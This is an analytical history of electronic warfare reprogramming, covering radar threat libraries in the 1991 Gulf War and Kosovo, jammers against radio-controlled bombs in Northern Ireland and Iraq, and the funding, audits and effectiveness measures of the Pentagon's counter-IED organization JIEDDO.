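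If an enemy and an ally own the same radar, a library can identify the model but not the owner. Programmers reduce the problem by tailoring files to a region, using lists of the equipment each force has there. This works less well when both owners are fighting in the same place. The crew then needs other information, such as the radar's location, and must either treat a friendly signal with suspicion or risk ignoring a hostile one.

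Hardware still limits what reprogramming can do, as it may have limited Israel's warning receivers in 1973. FAS's *AN/ALR-56M Radar Warning Receiver (RWR)* gives the ALR-56A receiver, for example, a range of 6 to 20 gigahertz. The 1994 instruction let operational commands authorize changes to tactics, settings and mission data, while hardware changes usually went through the Air Force's separate modification program. Hardware also ages, and FAS describes the ALR-69 as impossible to support by the early 1990s, even though its database could still be updated.

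### Iraq in 1991

American reprogramming centers had more than five months to prepare between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the start of the air campaign in January 1991. They needed to cover an unusual mixture of equipment, because Iraq's air defences combined Soviet and European radars and missiles, according to Air Power Australia. Litton's history lists the French Crotale, Franco-German Roland and American Improved Hawk missiles among the threats that coalition pilots faced, along with French-made aircraft. Coalition forces also had Hawks, so a Hawk radar signal could have come from either side.

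With Western equipment, analysts could at least ask the manufacturer's government about it. In September 1990 the Financial Times reported that American officials had asked the French defence ministry for technical details of Thomson-CSF equipment that Iraq had allegedly used to jam the communications of American surveillance aircraft. Thomson denied supplying such equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Said to Use French Electronics Gear* (1990).

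Air Force Magazine reported that specialists reprogrammed nearly all of the Air Force's countermeasure systems during the deployment and the war. When aircrews and analysts noticed new or altered missile radar signals, programmers changed the relevant equipment, tested it in flight and sent the results to the flight lines. After-action comments from the logistics center at Robins, in GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department collection of Gulf War records, list 28 changes to the operating code of 14 systems, for American and foreign users. Programmers completed these in about seven months. According to Vedula and colleagues, routine code changes took up to two years, so this was probably much faster than normal, although programmers may have begun some of the changes before the crisis.

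The center also found a faster way to send out its work. Before the crisis it had mainly distributed software as punched paper tape over AUTODIN. The after-action comments give AUTODIN an "A" for reliability but report duplicates and long messages that often arrived with parts missing. Engineers connected a special computer to a secure telephone and sent data directly to users, which cut transmission from hours to minutes, according to GulfLINK. Three years later the Air Force instruction still listed AUTODIN as the usual method and secure telephones as a backup.

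These records show that the organization could produce and deliver many updates in wartime. They don't establish that it met its goals, because they give the number of updates and a transmission time but not how long each enemy change went unnoticed or how long programmers took to respond to it. The organization also had months to prepare, which made its task easier than it would have been in a surprise attack.

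Losses were low. General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, said that surface-to-air missiles brought down "something like ten planes" although Iraq had fired thousands. Litton's history reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps lost seven aircraft in combat in 28,000 sorties, or 0.025%, and says that planners normally expected 0.3% in the first 24 hours of a war. Litton made many of the receivers and had an interest in crediting them. Horner gave part of the credit to aircraft that hunted radars with missiles. Iraqi operators risked being killed if they transmitted for more than a few seconds, which made it very difficult to guide a missile.

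Some of the success also came from the Air Force's decision to put a new jamming pod, the ALQ-184, into limited production almost two years before testing finished. If it had waited, production would have begun only in January 1991. The pods went to war without an auxiliary receiver that had caused trouble in testing, because the threats the receiver was meant for were irrelevant in Iraq.

### Kosovo in 1999

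During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo and Serbia, missiles shot down two American aircraft, an F-117 and an F-16, in about 38,000 sorties. Both were hit by the SA-3, a Soviet missile that Western analysts had studied for decades, so a missing library entry probably does not explain either loss. The small number of losses is also weak evidence that reprogramming was fast, because NATO relied on jamming aircraft, anti-radar missiles and flying above the reach of many weapons as well.

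The Yugoslav missile crews adapted mainly by changing their tactics. They moved their equipment often and turned on their radars rarely and only briefly. These tactics made it harder for them to hit anything, but many of their mobile launchers survived, and NATO had to keep protecting its strike aircraft until the campaign ended. Programmers could do little about this, since even a perfect threat library can't identify a radar that isn't transmitting.

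## Jammers against radio-controlled bombs in Northern Ireland and Iraq, 1972 to 2007

Armies cannot prepare for shop-bought bomb triggers the way an air force can prepare for a foreign radar, by recording its signals for years before having to fight against it. The triggers' signals are the same as those of ordinary doorbells, toys and telephones, and bombers can switch to a different product within days.

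### The contest in Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA, an armed group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, began setting off bombs by radio in 1972. British forces first used transmitters that swept the likely frequencies to detonate bombs early. This was risky in towns, where bystanders might be nearby. Later equipment jammed the signal instead.

The IRA had skilled technicians, and the two sides adapted to each other for two decades. The group switched frequencies, altered the coding of its signals and made triggers from photographic flash units and radar detectors. It also went back to the command wire, a cable that runs from the bomb to a person with a switch. Jammers can't block a signal that travels along a wire. The IRA's turn to snipers may also have been partly a response to the army's success at jamming. A jammer's transmissions can reveal its location, and a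 former IRA leader claimed that the group had learned to home in on them.

RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) introduced a study of five armed groups, including the IRA and Hezbollah, and argued that governments can direct their resources better if they understand how such groups learn. A group may respond to a new jammer in ways that have nothing to do with radio. Palestinian groups that faced Israeli jammers, for example, reportedly looked for less protected targets instead of building better triggers.

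American forces found it hard to draw on the experience of British specialists, who had already spent decades on the problem. *There was a two-year learning curve* (2007) describes how Pentagon secrecy rules hindered cooperation by keeping even close allies from seeing classified American information. The article is part of a Washington Post series based on more than 140 interviews, most of them anonymous, which Atkinson (2007) introduced in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*.

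### Acorn and the Warlocks

American troops first encountered radio-controlled bombs in Afghanistan in 2002. They had no mobile jammer for ordinary patrols, according to Atkinson's *The IED problem is getting out of control* (2007). Bomb-disposal teams carried a weak one that worked only in a fixed position, and the powerful sets that protected presidential motorcades were scarce and highly classified. But the Navy had been developing jammers since the 1980s to protect ships from bombs in foreign docks. Its specialists took an obsolete model from a warehouse and reconfigured it to match the frequencies of the Spider, a trigger Afghan bombers were using. The first few dozen of these jammers, called Acorn, arrived in November 2002, 45 days after the request.

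The Navy expected Acorn to last six months before the bombers found a way around it. But American forces, who eventually received more than 2,000 Acorn jammers, were still using them five years later because Afghan bombers were still using the Spider trigger. A jammer matched to one trigger would have been much less useful in Iraq, where bombers changed triggers often.

Army engineers had meanwhile converted an older device called Shortstop, which triggered the fuses of incoming artillery shells too early. With different computer chips and a modified ham radio antenna, it became a jammer called Warlock Green. Five went to Kuwait before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, because planners feared that Iraqi forces would use radio signals to blow up oil wells. No wells were found rigged that way, but by late summer the Army had sent out almost 100 Warlocks to counter roadside bombs.

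In June 2004 a substantial majority of radio triggers in Iraq were simple, low-power devices such as car key fobs and wireless doorbells. That summer the US Army began to send jammers designed for them, including Warlock Red. Warlock Red nearly eliminated this threat, and by mid-2005 low-power devices made up only about 6% of radio triggers. But the insurgents had moved to stronger transmitters and higher frequencies, against which many of the American jammers were inadequate.

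Technicians could update at least some of these early jammers. *Electronic Weapons* (2005), from the military news site StrategyPage, reports that in the autumn of 2004 bombers found frequencies the Warlock didn't cover, and that its manufacturer quickly updated it. The site also reports that by February 2005 troops had noticed that the bombers were outside its coverage again. StrategyPage names a different manufacturer than Atkinson does, so it may have confused the Warlock with another jammer. If its dates are roughly right, the bombers' two changes came about four months apart.

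### Duke, Chameleon and Baghdad's airwaves

By 2006 American forces had 14 types of jammer, which worked in two main ways. An active jammer transmits continuously on a preset list of frequencies. A reactive jammer scans for a threatening signal and transmits only when it finds one. *Risk of Using Past to Predict Future* (Dayton, 2009), a thesis by a US Army major, explains the trade-off. A reactive jammer can monitor more frequencies because it doesn't have to spread its power over all of them at once. But where many people are using radios, it may miss a signal or respond after the bomb has received its command.

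The Army wanted to replace its mixture of jammers with a single reactive jammer called Duke, and told manufacturers in December 2004 that it would phase out the Warlock. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Duncan Hunter, objected to giving up a working jammer for one that was still unproven. The Army ordered another 1,440 Warlocks the next month. The first Dukes reached Iraq in February 2006, 14 months after the announcement.

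The jammers performed badly at first, according to *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (Atkinson, 2007). War and looting had destroyed most of Iraq's telephone lines, so its 27 million people relied on unregulated mobile phones, walkie-talkies and long-range cordless phones. About 150,000 coalition troops added their own signals, and the mix varied by neighbourhood and time of day. The jammers had to pick out a bomber's signal from all this traffic, which the Army hadn't mapped before sending them in. By late spring officials were considering scrapping the Duke jammer.

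The alternative was Chameleon, an active jammer that the Marine Corps had bought as a backup. It was cruder but didn't depend on recognizing a signal in time, and technicians could reprogram it as triggers changed from key fobs to mobile phones. The Marines ordered 1,000 in November 2005 and eventually 10,000. Duke could also be reprogrammed, and its performance recovered after adjustments. By the summer of 2007, 13,000 Dukes had arrived. The Army's reprogramming team, which Fox describes, was still updating Duke in 2024.

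In 2007 the Pentagon was also buying a third generation of jammers, the programmable Spiral 2.1. It signed contracts worth more than $535 million for the first 7,450. Loading a new file couldn't remove all of these jammers' limits. Defense Industry Daily reports that in November 2010 the Navy ordered 425 upgrade kits to improve their coverage of one frequency band. The $16.7 million contract included spare parts and engineering support, and work was due to finish seven months later, in June 2011.

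### The Mother of All Spreadsheets

In the spring of 2006, keeping these jammers current depended on a file in Baghdad that staff called the Mother of All Spreadsheets. It listed the radio frequencies that insurgents used to trigger bombs. An Army intelligence officer tracked the frequencies, and a Navy electrical engineer matched them against the 14 types of jammer. Atkinson describes both as overworked.

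The National Security Agency, Navy electronic warfare specialists in Maryland and Army specialists in New Jersey then analysed the updated spreadsheet. Their work led to recommended changes to the jammers' settings. Staff e-mailed the new loadsets to units throughout Iraq, which had to load them onto their jammers. This took weeks, and by then the spreadsheet contained more frequencies, which needed another round of analysis and reprogramming. Hundreds of additional jammers were also arriving each month.

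Because the equipment varied, one new trigger frequency could require a separate decision for each of the 14 jammers, some of which might not be able to cover it. Specialists also had to avoid blocking friendly radios. An Army analysis found that American troops in Iraq were trying to manage 82,000 frequencies and more than 300 databases, many of which couldn't exchange data.

A list that was always out of date could still provide considerable protection. Suppose an update took three weeks and each group of bombers changed its triggers every four months. The formula for the protected share of time gives 1 − 21/120, or about 82%, for a patrol facing a single group. But American officials counted at least 160 insurgent cells. If each changed its triggers at that rate, the spreadsheet would need more than one correction a day. The analysts would never catch up, but most patrols would have a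 working loadset against the local bombers most of the time. The protected share would be much lower if bombers changed their triggers monthly, or if analysts needed several weeks just to notice a change.

Many losses occurred after analysts had done their work. Investigators of some fatal attacks found that proper jamming could have blocked the frequency the bomber used. Admiral Arch Macy, who commanded the Naval Surface Warfare Center, said that troops turned jammers on "thinking they were protected when they weren't". Others left the jammers in their shipping containers, or switched them off because they interfered with the troops' own radios. *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq* (Wilson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, noted that a soldier might have to shut off the jammer to send or receive a message. Insurgents could attack while it was off.

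When a jammer worked, troops usually had no way of knowing that anyone had tried to attack them, which reduced their confidence in it. These unnoticed attacks probably also distorted the spreadsheet, because analysts would learn more about the triggers that got through than about those the jammers stopped.

### The danger of planning from recent attacks

A loadset based on recent bombs can fail even if it arrives quickly. Suppose that bombers have three equally destructive triggers and a jammer has enough power to block any two. The bombers use each trigger a third of the time. By chance, the last six bombs include three with trigger A, two with B and one with C. A planner who relies on this record will block A and B and expect one bomb in six to get through, but on average one in three will. If the bombers work out what the jammer covers, they can use only C, and every bomb will get through.

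The planner could instead vary the loadset at random, blocking A and B, A and C, or B and C equally often. Each trigger would then get through a third of the time, whatever the bombers chose. Morse and Kimball had used the same reasoning for wartime countermeasures that each side could switch on or off.

Dayton tested a larger version with a computer simulation of 15 triggers and 21 frequency channels. The triggers differed in the damage they caused and in the power needed to block them. He calculated the attackers' best mixture, had the simulation draw a series of attacks from it, and then had the program choose the best loadset against those attacks. Defenders who used this approach tended to overestimate how much damage they would prevent, and they were likely to do worse than with the randomized strategy. The gap depended heavily on how many attacks they had observed. Insurgents could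 also mislead the defenders by using triggers that they didn't plan to rely on later.

The simulation assumed a single opponent who chose the best mixture. Bombers in Iraq belonged to many separate cells, used whatever parts they could get and often had favourite methods, so recent attacks were probably a better guide to future ones than in Dayton's model. His result still implies that it is risky to drop a trigger from the loadset because nobody has reported it lately, since the jammer may be why there are no reports.

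### Naval officers on Army patrols

The Army had let its electronic warfare skills decline after the Cold War. When the fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq started, they "rested on the shoulders of one contractor", an official said in Route Fifty's *Army shores up EM spectrum skills* (2007). The Navy had kept more of these skills because its ships and aircraft relied on jamming for protection against missiles.

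David Harrison, a Navy captain, spent the winter of 2005–06 in Baghdad trying to solve the jammer problem and concluded that combat units needed specialists on site. He and the commander of the counter-bomb brigade in Iraq put the number needed at almost 300. The first 33 arrived on 15 April 2006 after brief training in Washington state. They included submariners, aviators and engineers, most of whom would not normally have worked in Humvees. By November the Navy had 295 specialists in Iraq and the Air Force had 26, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2006).

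These officers adjusted jammers and antennas, and advised commanders on how to use them. Units had previously relied on rumour to decide which vehicles in a convoy should carry jammers and how far apart the vehicles should drive. An officer who solved these problems might save lives without adding any frequencies to the loadset. General Montgomery Meigs, who headed the Pentagon's counter-bomb effort, called the deployment "a stroke of genius".

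The Army also began to train its own people. It planned to move almost 3,000 officers and sergeants into electronic warfare within 18 months. Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up* describes a new career specialty for soldiers who manage radio frequencies, with an 11-week course that covered jammers.

Investigators in Iraq were also examining more of the bombs. In 2002 American forces had shipped captured Spider triggers to the United States for analysis. By 2007, 18 weapons intelligence teams were collecting evidence in Iraq, and technicians examined 112,000 items in the first seven months of that year. Much of this work was meant to identify bombmakers from fingerprints, so it is unclear how much it sped up updates to the loadsets. Scientists also built bombs that insurgents might make next and worked on ways to defeat them. Military cadets helped by inventing ways to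 flip a switch from a distance with cheap materials.

Coordination improved too. The Pentagon put the Navy in charge of coordinating all the services' jammers, and Duke gradually replaced older models. In May 2007 one convoy near Baghdad was still using both Dukes and an older type, but by then troops had become much better at using active and reactive jammers together.

### Back on the wire

American commanders wanted to force bombers to use wires instead of radio triggers, an aim they summed up as "Put them back on the wire." They expected wires to be easier to find, and a bomber at the end of a wire easier to catch.

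The jammers led bombers in Iraq to change their triggers. In early 2006, as many as 70% of bombs in some areas were radio-controlled. By the summer, fewer than half of all bombs were, and by the autumn of 2007 only about 10%. The 70% figure covers the worst areas and the 10% figure the whole country, so they aren't directly comparable, but the decline was still large. Command wires rose to 40% of triggers, and more than a quarter of triggers were victim-operated, such as pressure plates that a tyre or boot sets off.

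The number of bombs grew at the same time. American forces recorded about 50 incidents a day in January 2006 and about 100 a day in 2007, including bombs found before they exploded. If half of the bombs were radio-controlled at the start of 2006, the monthly number of radio-controlled bombs fell from about 750 to 300, while the number of other bombs rose from about 750 to 2,700. There were 20,781 attacks in the first seven months of 2007.

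Wires made some bombers easier to catch. In northern Iraq, American operations killed an average of 71 suspected bomb-planters a week in the spring of 2007, up from 22 the previous autumn. But a new task force with drones, helicopters and spotter aircraft had also begun hunting them. Finding the wires was harder than planners had hoped. Some airborne radars could detect a thin wire on the surface but not under the soil, while others could penetrate the soil but produced images that were too blurred. Iraqi roadsides were also full of discarded wire and rubbish.

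On 7 May 2007 Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Gadson was travelling through Baghdad in a convoy of four armoured Humvees, each with a jammer. A bomber in a nearby building used a command wire to explode three artillery shells under the road, and Gadson lost both legs. Nobody had seen the wire or the bomber.

Some of the replacements for radio-controlled bombs were also deadlier than other bombs. Explosively formed penetrators, which fire a slug of copper through armour, often had infrared triggers that reacted to a warm vehicle and were unaffected by jammers. An Israeli colonel had repeatedly warned American officials to expect them, because Hezbollah had already used them against Israel. The penetrators made up about 3% of bombs in 2007, but had caused 17% of American bomb deaths since 2004. Bombs buried deep under roads made up 15% of bombs and caused more than half of coalition deaths in early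 summer 2007, so each killed, on average, at least five times as many troops as other bombs did.

Jammers were only part of the reason for these changes. Bombers began to bury large charges mainly because thicker armour was defeating smaller ones, and the first penetrators appeared in Iraq before most of the jammers arrived.

### Why deaths fell after May 2007

Atkinson wrote in October 2007 that the threat from roadside bombs had "barely diminished". An earlier part of the series, *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (2007), reported that coalition casualties per bomb had steadily declined while the number of bombs rose. The totals in the series allow a rough comparison:

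| | March 2003 to December 2006 | January to September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb attacks in Iraq | 56,000 | 25,000 |
| American deaths from bombs | About 1,600 | 440 |
| Attacks per American death | About 35 | About 57 |
| American deaths per month | About 36 | About 49 |

Each bomb became less likely to kill Americans, but bombers planted so many more of them that monthly deaths rose. Lethality fell for many reasons. Troops in Iraq had learned to find more than half of the bombs before they exploded, up from about one in ten early in the war, and they had better armour and medical care.

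Noah Shachtman, who covered national security for Wired, gave the jammers much more credit. He wrote in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (2011) that they had "eventually robbed the Iraq insurgency of its most potent weapon". In a radio interview, summarized in WBEZ's *U.S. Military Searches For A Device To Stop IEDs*, he said the number of soldiers hurt fell from 1,000 a month to a dozen once the jammers worked, which took about four years. His article began with an invitation from ITT, the contractor that had made most of the jammers and was developing a successor.

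Shachtman's figures also need care. His figure of 1,000 a month can only have been a peak, because Atkinson's total of 21,200 Americans killed or wounded by bombs averages about 390 a month. His figure of a dozen is close to the number of deaths in a good month in 2008, so he may have compared injuries with deaths.

Deaths nevertheless fell steeply. Atkinson reported that bombs killed 88 Americans in May 2007 and 27 in September. Microwave Journal (2008), an electronics trade magazine, reports 92 deaths in May 2007 and 11 in May 2008. The decline was just becoming visible when Atkinson concluded that the threat had barely diminished.

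The timing makes it unlikely that jammers were the main cause of the fall in deaths. Radio-controlled bombs had been declining since mid-2006, yet deaths were still high in May 2007. Deaths then fell by more than two-thirds in four months, at a time when most bombs didn't use radio. Bomb attacks of all kinds also fell by about 16% between March and July. Jammers can make a radio trigger useless, but they don't directly affect how many people are willing to plant a bomb triggered by wire.

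Other changes fit the dates better. President Bush had announced a surge of troops in January 2007, and many Sunni fighters who had been attacking Americans were changing sides. These changes could reduce the number of bombers and bring in information about those who remained. In May, Bush also authorized the National Security Agency to attack the phones and computers that insurgents used to plan bombings, according to an article by Shane Harris summarized in emptywheel's *The Cyber-Surge* (2009). Officials told Harris that the attacks had been as important as the surge, but people who run a secret program may overrate it, as contractors may overrate their jammers.

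Pentagon officials credited the fall between May 2007 and May 2008 to about 7,000 new mine-resistant vehicles, help from Iraqis, better intelligence and better training. The vehicles can't explain much of the early decline, because factories were still increasing production in the summer of 2007. The officials didn't mention jammers, but jammers' capabilities were secret, so the omission is only weak evidence that they mattered little.

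Deaths in 2007 would probably have been higher without jammers. Before the improvements of 2006, radio-controlled bombs had caused more than half of American combat deaths, and they let a bomber attack from a safe distance without laying a wire. If the jammers had failed, the insurgents could have kept using these bombs alongside the wires, pressure plates and penetrators. No published figure separates the lives saved by jammers from those saved by armour, the surge or the changes of allegiance.

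In 2008, an engineer at Sierra Nevada, which made portable jammers, told Microwave Journal that insurgents were "being driven away" from radio control. He thought the military now needed to concentrate on detecting bombs instead of just jamming their triggers.

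## The Pentagon's counter-bomb organization and its audits, 2003 to 2015

A new loadset could reach a jammer in Iraq within weeks, but armour, robots and bomb detectors took much longer because the Pentagon's normal procurement took years. The Pentagon therefore set up a separate organization to buy countermeasures faster. By late 2008 Congress had given that organization and its predecessors almost $14 billion and wanted to know what the money had achieved.

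### From an Army task force to JIEDDO

In October 2003 the US Army formed a 12-person task force under Brigadier General Joseph Votel to counter roadside bombs. *Defeating the IED* (Carr, 2011), a thesis by a Marine officer who had worked against roadside bombs in Iraq, reports that most of the task force's members were infantry officers with little training in mines or explosives. Votel thought they could bring the threat under control within six months.

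The other services ran their own projects. No single body was responsible for coordinating this work before 2006, according to *Warfighter Support* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). One result was that the Marines' active jammers kept triggering the Army's reactive jammers until they overheated.

In 2004 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, asked for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon created a joint task force the next year. Carr quotes a Newsweek account of its first meeting, where officers spent about 90 minutes discussing the transfer of four bomb-sniffing dogs from the Air Force to the Army. Nobody at the meeting could promise the $35,000 needed to fly the dogs to Iraq.

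In January 2006 the Deputy Secretary of Defense replaced the task force with the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which reported directly to him. Its mission was to lead and coordinate the Pentagon's efforts to "defeat IEDs as weapons of strategic influence". By 2008 it had about 3,100 staff, many of them contractors.

### Colorless money and three lines of effort

Congress normally votes separate sums for research, procurement and operations, and the Pentagon needs approval from congressional committees to move money between them. JIEDDO's money was "colorless", meaning it could go to any of these purposes without prior approval, and JIEDDO had three years to commit it. If a robot passed its tests in March, managers could move money from research to buying more robots that month.

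The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008), a report by its oversight subcommittee, shows that annual funding grew from $100 million in 2004 to about $4.4 billion in 2007. Most of the money came from emergency war funding, which Congress examined less closely than the regular defence budget. Congress later required monthly spending reports. Carr accepts that flexible money may have been critical to speed, but calls it "a recipe for fraud, waste, and abuse".

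JIEDDO divided its work into three lines of effort, with the remaining 2% of its money going to staff and infrastructure:

| Line of effort | Aim | Examples | Share of 2007 and 2008 funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat the device | Find bombs, stop them exploding or limit the damage | Jammers, robots, mine rollers | 56% |
| Attack the network | Find the people who pay for, build and plant bombs | Surveillance aircraft sensors, forensic teams | 30% |
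| Train the force | Teach troops to recognize and avoid bombs | Practice roads lined with mock bombs | 12% |

Attacking the network was an early idea that took years to organize. Atkinson reports that Army officers were already talking in 2003 about moving the effort "left of boom", meaning earlier on the timeline than the explosion. By 2008 JIEDDO had an operations center that combined intelligence from many agencies for units planning raids and patrols. But a military study that year found 185 separate Pentagon efforts to attack hostile networks, with nobody coordinating them.

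### From urgent request to equipment

A request usually came from a commander in Iraq or Afghanistan, who described a gap that endangered troops. The Joint Staff could confirm the need within days or weeks. JIEDDO then told companies and laboratories what it wanted and evaluated their proposals. Its director could approve projects under $25 million, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense decided on larger ones. JIEDDO tested the equipment, sent it to the field if it passed, and assessed it there. It then had to end the project or hand it to one of the armed services, normally within 24 months.

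JIEDDO aimed to find and develop a countermeasure within 4 to 12 months, and to deploy and assess it within 12 to 24. There is little evidence of how long these steps actually took. Officials told the House subcommittee that the process had shortened the wait for equipment "from years to months". Deliveries could still take a while after JIEDDO approved the money. The *Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) records that troops had received 322 of 700 small robots by the end of September 2008. Manufacturers had built more than 8,000 of a new vehicle jammer, and 5,602 of them were on vehicles.

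Even the shortest of these targets was too slow to keep up with changes in individual triggers. If bombers changed triggers every four months and a new device took four months to develop, each device would be ready only when the bombers had moved on, and the protected share of time would be zero. JIEDDO's equipment therefore had to remain useful after the bombers changed their methods or, like jammers, accept new settings. This may help explain why Carr found that the simpler purchases, such as armour, mine rollers and closed-circuit cameras, were the most effective. Armour protects against a blast whatever trigger sets it off, although bombers can respond with a larger bomb.

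### The Rhino and Trailblazer II

The Rhino was one of JIEDDO's simplest devices and probably one of its successes. In May 2006 troops in Iraq began to counter heat-sensing infrared triggers by hanging a glow plug, a heating element from a diesel engine, inside an ammunition can in front of their vehicles. The hot can set off the bomb before the vehicle reached it.

JIEDDO paid for a refined version of the Rhino and had more than 16,000 in Iraq 28 months after the first ones appeared. It also supplied upgrade kits that monitored the heater, started work on a version for Afghan terrain, and transferred the program to the armed services. Soldiers had already invented the Rhino and tried it on the road, so it had a head start over most projects.

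JIEDDO reported that troops had come to rely on the Rhino, and published a photograph of one that still worked after a direct hit from an explosively formed penetrator. This is good evidence that troops wanted the device. To know how many casualties it prevented, JIEDDO would also have needed to count the bombs the Rhino set off early and check whether bombers had learned to compensate, for instance by adding a short delay.

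Trailblazer II failed at a much earlier stage, in testing, and JIEDDO cancelled it in the 2008 fiscal year. It was a high-power radio transmitter meant to neutralize bombs, one of several projects that tried to do this with radio energy. Carr describes the general approach as sending a strong pulse that sets a bomb off early or destroys its circuits. Such a pulse was attractive because it might work without a list of trigger frequencies. In the same fiscal year, JIEDDO tested two competing kits for driving a Humvee by remote control, dropped the one that performed poorly and continued with the other.

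These cancellations are an acceptable result of working fast. General Montgomery Meigs, JIEDDO's former director, told the subcommittee's chairman that the organization had to be able to take risks and sometimes fail. The House Armed Services Committee agreed that higher risks were acceptable while troops were dying. People in the field also had to deal with less promising ideas. Carr encountered attempts to train bees to find bombs, and a man who wanted to use transcendental meditation to remove the enemy's desire to make them.

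Equipment that passed its tests but then contributed little would have been harder to spot. In 2008 JIEDDO paid for 538 vehicle-mounted cameras on 25-foot masts, and reported that the system found at least four bombs that year before they exploded. Many of the cameras may not have arrived yet, and crews also used them to look for gunmen and people waiting to trigger bombs. A manager deciding whether to buy another 500 would still need to know how many bombs the crews would have found without them.

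### What the auditors found

The House subcommittee held hearings, interviewed officials and visited military commands, but its staff didn't have time to go to Iraq or Afghanistan and couldn't see some documents. The subcommittee praised JIEDDO's contributions to training, intelligence and fast purchasing, and commanders and veterans generally spoke well of the organization. But the subcommittee found that JIEDDO seemed unaware of some of the Pentagon's other counter-bomb work, although its job was to lead all of it. The subcommittee concluded that "the Nation does not yet know" whether JIEDDO was winning.

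GAO had reached a similar conclusion in March 2007. The House report quotes GAO's finding that JIEDDO had no strategic plan and so couldn't assess whether it was making the right investments. JIEDDO had also funded some armour projects and rejected others without clearly defining what counted as a counter-bomb solution. It wrote a 47-page strategy that July, but the Deputy Secretary told it to shorten the document. The subcommittee found the published version too general to guide spending.

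In October 2009 GAO recommended that JIEDDO learn more about other counter-bomb projects, plan properly for handing over its own projects, and define which training it would fund. The Pentagon generally agreed. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) then examined how far JIEDDO had measured the effectiveness of its spending and followed its own approval process. According to Carr, GAO criticized JIEDDO for lacking satisfactory measures and wanted it to build feedback into its programs so that it could evaluate each one.

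Carr blames JIEDDO's mission. A weapon's "strategic influence" depends largely on how politicians and the public react to it, so an organization that buys equipment can't be expected to control that influence. He compares JIEDDO's task to making insurgents stop using AK-47 rifles. He thinks the Pentagon should have told JIEDDO to make vehicles and bases less vulnerable and to help find the people behind the bombs.

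That would have been a clearer mission, but it wouldn't have answered GAO's objection, because JIEDDO would still have had to find out whether a particular camera or robot made vehicles safer. Some comparisons were possible because equipment arrived in batches. For example, while 322 units had a robot and 378 were waiting for one, analysts could have compared the two groups' casualties on similar roads. They would have had to allow for commanders sending the first robots to the most dangerous places. By late 2008 JIEDDO had begun a cruder version of this, tracking changes in the enemy's triggers and tactics against the arrival dates of new equipment.

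### Nine bombs per casualty

JIEDDO's main evidence of success was the number of bombs needed to kill or wound one member of the coalition. In June 2003, according to JIEDDO, each bomb caused more than one casualty on average. By the end of 2008 insurgents had to plant more than nine bombs to cause one. JIEDDO's defenders argued that the enemy had to work much harder for each casualty. This was a real gain, since at the 2003 rate the same number of bombs would have caused more than nine times as many casualties.

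The House subcommittee objected that insurgents could make up for the lower success rate by planting more bombs. According to Carr, bomb incidents rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 2,000 in June 2006. If the casualty rate had fallen from one per bomb to one per nine bombs over that period, monthly casualties would still have risen tenfold, from 22 to about 222.

By 2008 both the number of bombs in Iraq and the harm from each were falling. JIEDDO reported that incidents in September 2008 were at 33% of their level a year earlier, and coalition casualties from bombs were at 16%. Each incident was causing about half as many casualties as before (16 ÷ 33 = 0.48). The drop in incidents accounted for more of the improvement, since it alone would have cut casualties to 33% of their earlier level, compared with 48% for the drop in harm per incident. JIEDDO gave part of the credit to the surge,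 the Sunni fighters' change of sides, stronger Iraqi forces and a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr.

The drop in harm per incident is better evidence that countermeasures worked, but JIEDDO hadn't paid for all of them. GAO put JIEDDO's total funding through fiscal year 2009 at more than $16 billion, while the Pentagon's separate program for mine-resistant vehicles had received $22.7 billion. Those vehicles also improved the measure that JIEDDO preferred.

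In Afghanistan, by contrast, incidents were about 25% higher in the 2008 fiscal year than in the year before, and coalition casualties from bombs nearly doubled between September 2007 and September 2008. Carr suggests that the vehicle-based equipment bought for Iraq was less useful on Afghanistan's rough terrain.

JIEDDO also tracked how often troops used its services. Requests to its operations center rose from 805 in 2007 to 1,746 in 2008, which suggests that units found the answers helpful. Visits to its secure website reportedly rose from 1,604 to 182,000, but congressional staff who went to the center learned that most of these visits came from JIEDDO's own employees looking up information to answer requests.

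A measure tied to a particular action could be more informative. In 2008 investigators traced electronic bomb parts to Sea Sun, an Iraqi company that was a front for al-Qaeda in Iraq, and coalition forces detained several of its members. JIEDDO reported that bombs using those parts then became much less common, so the arrests probably disrupted the supply, although the bombers may have switched to other parts.

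JIEDDO could therefore make a plausible case for some of its work, such as the Rhino and the Sea Sun investigation. But it could not show how many casualties most of its purchases had prevented, or whether the same money would have saved more lives elsewhere.

### After the wars wound down

In September 2013 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered JIEDDO to shrink along with the forces it supported, while keeping its essential capabilities. It became a defence agency in March 2015 and was renamed the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency (JIDA) the next month. The U.S. Army's *Smaller Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency tackles new challenges* puts its staff at about 400 and its budget at about $500 million, compared with a budget of more than $4 billion in 2008. In November 2015 Congress required the Pentagon to plan JIDA's transfer to an existing agency or military department. The Pentagon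 chose the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, with the move due in October 2016.

JIDA's *Concept of Operations*, written for the move, provided for 368 government staff. JIEDDO had only 276 permanent non-contractor staff in 2008, so most of the cuts fell on contractors and temporary wartime staff. The plan kept the colorless three-year fund, advisers stationed with deployed troops, and contracts that could expand quickly in a new war. A full wartime effort would still need extra money from Congress. The plan also extended the mission to other improvised threats, although JIEDDO's director had warned in 2008 that widening it too quickly could make the organization lose its "laser-like focus".

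Much of the equipment depended on the armed services for long-term support. The services had to fit JIEDDO's projects into budgets with a different timetable, and the House Armed Services Committee had warned that useful projects could end for lack of money. Tranchemontagne (2016) wrote in *The Enduring IED Problem* that some wartime innovations had entered military doctrine or permanent programs, while others had been shelved or were still under temporary arrangements.

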